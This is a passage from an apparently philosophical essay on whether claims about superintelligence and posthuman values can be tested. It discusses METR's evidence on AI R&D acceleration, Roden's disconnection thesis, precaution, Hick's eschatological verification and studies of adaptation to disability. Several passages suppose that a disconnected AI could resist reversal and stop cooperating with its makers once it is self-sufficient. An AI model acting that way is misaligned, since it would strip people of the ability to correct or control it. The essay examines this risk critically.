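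There are some hints of this. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If the newer model scored fewer than about five points higher, that doubling would be a gain of more than 15% per point. But these figures come from informal polls, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Making employees faster also doesn't speed up every part of research.

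METR's main figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is also hard to see in publicly available models and becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

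Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details would help others go faster. Both his reason and suspicion about the timing are reasonable. The claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, but for now very few people can try to refute it.

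Other evidence supports the sceptics. One test uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had found 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about sixteen hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models the already improved program and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Naam (2026) made a broader sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

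A burst of progress may also end when one step has no room left for improvement. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing power used to train a model. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the total would only halve, and further gains would have to come from the other. Some new algorithms also work well only on very large computers, so finding them faster would help little until somebody built the hardware.

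Still, the evidence has weakened Thorstad's complaint. When he wrote, people who expected machines to speed up AI research relied mostly on analogies and assumed growth rates. They now have measurements of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But a year or two of faster progress is far from growth that continues until machines greatly exceed every human mind, and Thorstad's doubts about diminishing returns still apply to such growth. Cunningham and his METR colleague Parker Whitfill say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is much weaker than predicting one.

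### What a date leaves open

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions of when something will happen from conditional predictions, such as the claim that if people build a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment. Anyone can check a predicted date by waiting for it, but a conditional prediction can be proved wrong only if its condition comes true, which may never happen.

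Nearly all claims about posthuman values are conditional on a transition happening. Suppose two friends both expect superintelligence in 2040, but one agrees with Kurzweil that posthumans will have more love in their lives, and the other agrees with Vinge that good and evil will no longer apply to them. After reading METR's report, they both change the date to 2035. Neither has any reason to change her mind about posthuman values, because faster progress at Anthropic is equally likely whichever of them is right. For the same reason, Vinge could be right about 2030 and wrong about everything that follows.

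Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters is more directly relevant to the dispute, but only to whether people could understand a greater mind, not to what such a mind would value. Evidence about how superintelligence will be reached is also somewhat relevant. Kurzweil expects posthumans to keep human values partly because he thinks they will be people who have merged with their machines. If machines become superintelligent long before anyone can merge with them, the first posthumans will never have been human, and his supporters will need a different reason to expect love from them.

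## What could be learned only after a transition

Faster progress at Anthropic could not settle which of the two friends was right about posthuman values. The philosopher David Roden thinks people can judge posthuman life only once some exists, and concludes that they have an interest in creating it.

### The disconnection thesis

Roden's argument depends on an unusual definition of "posthuman". He uses the term "Wide Human" for a network of people and everything that depends on the network and helps keep it going, such as cities, pets and toothbrushes. People depend on it too. Hardly anyone could multiply large numbers, for example, without a number system that other people invented. A posthuman is a being that came out of this network but, because of some technical change, can function and reproduce outside it. Its descendants are also posthuman. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis.

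*Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) specifies that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise a ruined castle or a discarded phone would count as posthuman, because they no longer serve a human purpose.

This definition depends on independence, not ability. Bostrom's woman who is healthy at 300 would not be posthuman if she still bought her food in shops, but a much less intelligent machine would be if it could mine its own metal, make its own spare parts and build copies of itself. No current AI system can do this, since people make its chips and supply its electricity.

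Roden wanted a definition that left open whether posthumans would be better than humans. The Borg, a collective of cyborgs in *Star Trek*, have formidable technology, but each member can no longer reflect and act for itself, so it would be odd to call them enhanced. He also wanted to avoid claiming that humans share an essence that posthumans lack.

If humans had an essence, some posthumans would be easier to judge. For example, if moral agency were essential to humans, people would know in advance that losing it was one way to become posthuman, and they could ask how bad that would be. Roden compares this method to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. He rejects it because he doubts that essences exist, but part of it works without them, since losing moral agency might be terrible whether or not it is essential to being human. If Roden is right, people can't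 know in advance which abilities a transition would remove and which it would add.

### Why the facts might have to wait

Roden's reason is that posthuman traits would probably be what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls diachronically emergent. A trait is emergent in this sense if it results from a process that takes time, and nobody can derive it from the starting state without letting the process run.

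The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a simple example. Each cell in a grid is either live or dead. A live cell stays alive at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern with only five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. The rules completely determine that number, but the only known way to find it is to work through the steps.

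Roden thinks observing the first transition could make later ones of the same type predictable. A detailed simulation might make the first one predictable too, but in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden suspects that any simulation good enough to do this would be powerful enough to cause a singularity itself.

He supports his view by noting that nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the effects of computers from George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work on logic. This is good evidence that people can't foresee the distant effects of research, but weaker evidence that they can't foresee the effects of a machine that engineers have built and are about to switch on. People can also usually predict something about a system with emergent behavior. For example, a player can prove before running any pattern in the Game of Life that it will never spread faster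 than one cell per step.

### The posthuman impasse

In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), Roden described a dilemma he calls the posthuman impasse. People whose technology may produce posthumans ought to consider whether the result would be good, because they would be partly responsible for it. They cannot yet do this if posthumans might be very different from humans, for instance by having experiences without a self. But the stakes are too high for them to ignore the question.

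Even if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a judge who cannot yet decide a case because she has not heard the evidence has a duty to hear it. Roden reasons similarly about posthumans. People could evaluate posthumans after a disconnection, so those who ought to evaluate them have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman. He thinks becoming posthuman is better than watching, because those who change may be able to shape what posthuman life is like.

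The comparison also shows what is wrong with this solution, since a judge does not commit a crime to hear evidence about it. If people have a duty to evaluate the posthumans they create, they can also fulfil it by creating none. Roden objects that they would then be rejecting posthuman life without knowing its value. They would, but people reasonably decline many things whose value they don't know, especially things they could not undo.

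### Precaution

Roden discusses an objection based on the precautionary principle, which requires anyone proposing an action that may cause great harm to show that it won't cause that harm. If posthuman traits emerge only over time, nobody could show this in advance, so the principle seems to forbid making posthumans.

He replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-term effects would also forbid giving up a technology, since that has uncertain effects too. A more reasonable principle would require some evidence of possible harm before anyone took precautions. But he thinks evidence about a particular technology will appear only when it is almost ready to produce posthumans, so people have to develop it that far to learn whether they should be cautious. In the earlier abstract he went further, claiming that precaution makes sense only when people know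 the worst case, which they do not.

This last claim is hard to accept, because Roden himself lists the rapid extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. People can see that this would be a disaster without knowing anything else about posthumans. His main reply is better, but it only supports developing a technology until the danger becomes visible, not taking the final step.

After that step, the knowledge may come too late to use. Suppose that creating posthumans is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, and that creating none is worth 0. If people could see the result and undo a bad one at a total cost of 1, trying would have an expected value of

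0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5.

If people could not undo the change, the expected value would be −5. They would learn the same thing either way, but they could act on it only if the change were reversible. Disconnection makes an irreversible change more likely, because a being that no longer needs people can more easily stop them from reversing it.

People might not even notice the final step. According to a review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his argument implies that people will probably identify dangerous technologies too late. Roden says in his 2018 paper that the disconnection thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection occurs. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any detail of its own body. If nobody can infer mental states from physical ones, the agent could never work out what a given alteration would make it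 believe or want. The ideas of belief and desire would therefore be useless to it, and people might not recognise it as an agent at all. This weakens his earlier reply to the precautionary objection, because that reply assumed that people could spot a dangerous technology once it was nearly ready.

The 2018 paper also raises the question of who should decide. A fair decision might have to give posthumans a say, but there will be none to consult until somebody has decided to create them. Parents can't consult a child before conceiving it either, but their problem is milder because they know roughly what a child's life is like.

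People might learn some of this more safely in small steps. Roden allows that disconnection could happen gradually, and that some of the altered beings might still be able to talk to humans. A volunteer could live for a year with an implant that enlarged her memory, then switch it off and describe the year to her friends. People could learn a good deal about memory implants from such trials, but much less about disconnection, because everyone involved would still depend on other people. A machine that gets its electricity from its makers has a reason to cooperate with them, and it would lose that reason once it could run its own power station. People could not be sure of reversing a trial that included that change.

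### Confirmation after death

The philosopher of religion John Hick defended belief in God with a similar appeal to later experience. Hick (1960), in *Theology and Verification*, responded to the kind of challenge Flew had raised with his story of the invisible gardener. Hick imagined two men travelling the only road there is, one believing that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things along the way, and neither can prove the other wrong. But they will see who was right when they turn the last corner, so they have been disagreeing about a fact all along. Hick thought experiences after death could confirm the Christian belief in God in the same way. This is known as eschatological verification, from the theological term for the last things.

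Experience could confirm an undated prediction of a singularity but never refute it. Hick gave two other examples of such claims. One is that three sevens occur in a row somewhere in the endless decimal digits of π. Computers have since found such a run, but the same logic applies to a longer run that has not yet been found. The other is that there is life after death. If I survive my death, I will find out that the claim is true, but if I do not, I will not exist to find out that it is false.

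Kavka (1976), in *Eschatological Falsification*, argued that on Hick's own assumptions people could also refute the claim that God exists. Hick had once written that a believer might meet an all-powerful and wholly evil being after death, which would disprove that a loving God exists. But nobody can refute by experience the claim that people survive death.

Claims about posthumans differ from one another in the same respect.

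| Claim | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| I will be conscious after I die | I will find out | Nobody can find out by experience |
| Posthumans will let humanity survive | Humans can watch it happen, though never for all time | No human will be left to confirm it |
| No human will ever understand a posthuman | Nobody can be sure, because someone may yet succeed | One success would refute it |
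| I will survive if a computer copies my mind and my body dies | The copy will remember being me | The copy will remember being me |

People could refute the claim about understanding but never fully confirm it, which is the reverse of Hick's examples. The claim about copying is harder to test than survival after death. Hick assumed that someone who remembered dying would know she had survived. But a computer copy of a woman would have her memories whether it was the same person or only resembled her, so its confidence that she had survived would not be evidence either way.

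The claim about humanity's survival recalls another of Hick's examples. A geologist predicts that ice will cover the Earth in 15 million years, and it does, but by then humans have died out. Hick noted that we could say the prediction had been verified, because it came true, or that it had not, because nobody was left to verify it. He was interested only in verification by human beings. If posthumans replaced humanity, they might know how things had turned out, but no human would.

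Hick's claim also met an objection about meaning from the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who argued in *Eschatological Verification* (1963) that nobody could recognise the fulfilment of God's purpose without already understanding what it would mean for God to have a purpose. Hick had compared believers to children who do not yet know what adulthood is like, but Nielsen answered that children see adults every day. The same objection applies to someone who says only that posthuman life will be good in ways no human can conceive, because she has not said what would confirm it. But if she predicts that posthumans will have less pain and more friends, people already know roughly what to look for.

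The most important difference is that Hick's travellers have no choice about the road. Everyone dies, so a believer gives up nothing by waiting to see. A posthuman transition may never happen unless people bring it about, and they would have to accept its risks to get the answer.

### Who could report the result

If some people do become posthuman, we could apply the test that John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) for deciding which of two pleasures is better. The test is to ask people who have experienced both and accept the preference of all or almost all of them. Mill thought that it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagreed did so because he knew only his own side of the question.

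By this test, a posthuman who used to be human seems to be the right person to ask. People who stayed human, like Mill's fool, know only their own side, as would a machine that had never been human. But Mill also required the judges to be equally able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure. He thought people who chose lower pleasures had often lost the capacity for higher ones, and he did not count their choice against his view. The preference of a posthuman who could no longer enjoy human pleasures would not count either. Restoring her human mind might not help, since it might be unable to hold her memories of posthuman life.

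As with Nora, the operation may have produced her preference. Suppose 95 out of 100 people approve of their new lives. If the operation would have made 95 out of 100 approve of any life, however dull or lonely, their approval is no evidence that the new life is good. An operation that left people able to regret it would produce more informative reports, even if only 70 approved.

### What people report after becoming disabled

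No one has yet become posthuman in Roden's sense, but psychologists have studied people whose lives changed greatly in other ways. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues compared 49 patients on kidney dialysis with 49 healthy people. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that prompted them at random moments to record their mood. The researchers found no clear difference in mood between the groups, although the healthy participants predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis.

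This suggests that people are poor at predicting how they would feel after such a change, but the study did not measure the patients' moods before they became ill. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues had the same limitation. Its 29 paralysed accident victims rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for the 22 people in the comparison group, although many people cite the study as showing that paralysed people are as happy as everyone else. The victims rated their happiness before the accident at 4.41, while the comparison group rated their own past at only 3.32. The victims may have been unusually happy people, but it is more likely that their loss made the past look better. A posthuman's memory of human life could also be distorted, in either direction.

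Later researchers used surveys that the same people answered every year, so they had answers from before the disability began. According to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*, Richard Lucas followed 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. He also followed 272 people in Britain for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop compared with ordinary differences between people, and did not return to its earlier level.

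Researchers disagree about how far people recover. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated in *Does happiness adapt?* (2008) that people regain about 30% to 50% of the well-being they lose, depending on how severe the disability is, though they called their calculations illustrative. Pagán-Rodríguez found in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (2010) that disabled men eventually became as satisfied as men without disabilities. He used the same German survey as Lucas, covering 1984 to 2006, but studied only men aged 21 to 58, which may explain part of the difference.

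Recovery also depends on what has changed. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues examined twenty years of data from the German survey. They could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood or the birth of a child, but found little sign that men got used to unemployment. Their results do not show that people adapt completely to the first four events, because a small lasting effect is hard to detect.

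These results do not show that people always adapt or that outsiders always predict correctly. They also depend on how people answer the question. Replication Index (2026) describes well-being as people's evaluation of their lives against their ideals, so a person's score can rise because her life has improved or because she has lowered her ideals. A posthuman transition might change both her life and her ideals, and a single score would not show how much each change contributed.

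One study comes close to testing Mill's proposal. A colostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and it can be permanent or temporary. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy. Former patients would have given up much more than current patients, and about as much as people who had never had one. Both groups of patients had lived with and without a colostomy, yet they disagreed, and Mill's test gives us no way to decide which group to believe. Perhaps the former patients had forgotten how well they had coped, or perhaps the current patients were making the best of something they could not change.

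Disability and illness usually take abilities away, whereas many transhumanists hope to gain some. Sidney Bradford had been blind since he was ten months old when surgeons restored his sight at 52. The psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace reported that he was excited at first, but soon found the world drab and became depressed. He died less than two years after the operations. One case shows little about how people usually respond to a new ability, but it shows that a report from the first weeks can be misleading.

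Before the first volunteers became posthuman, researchers could ask them how satisfied they were, what they valued and how they expected to feel afterwards. They could ask similar people who declined the operation the same questions, and keep surveying both groups for many years. If the posthumans later said that their human lives had been miserable, others could check this against their earlier answers.
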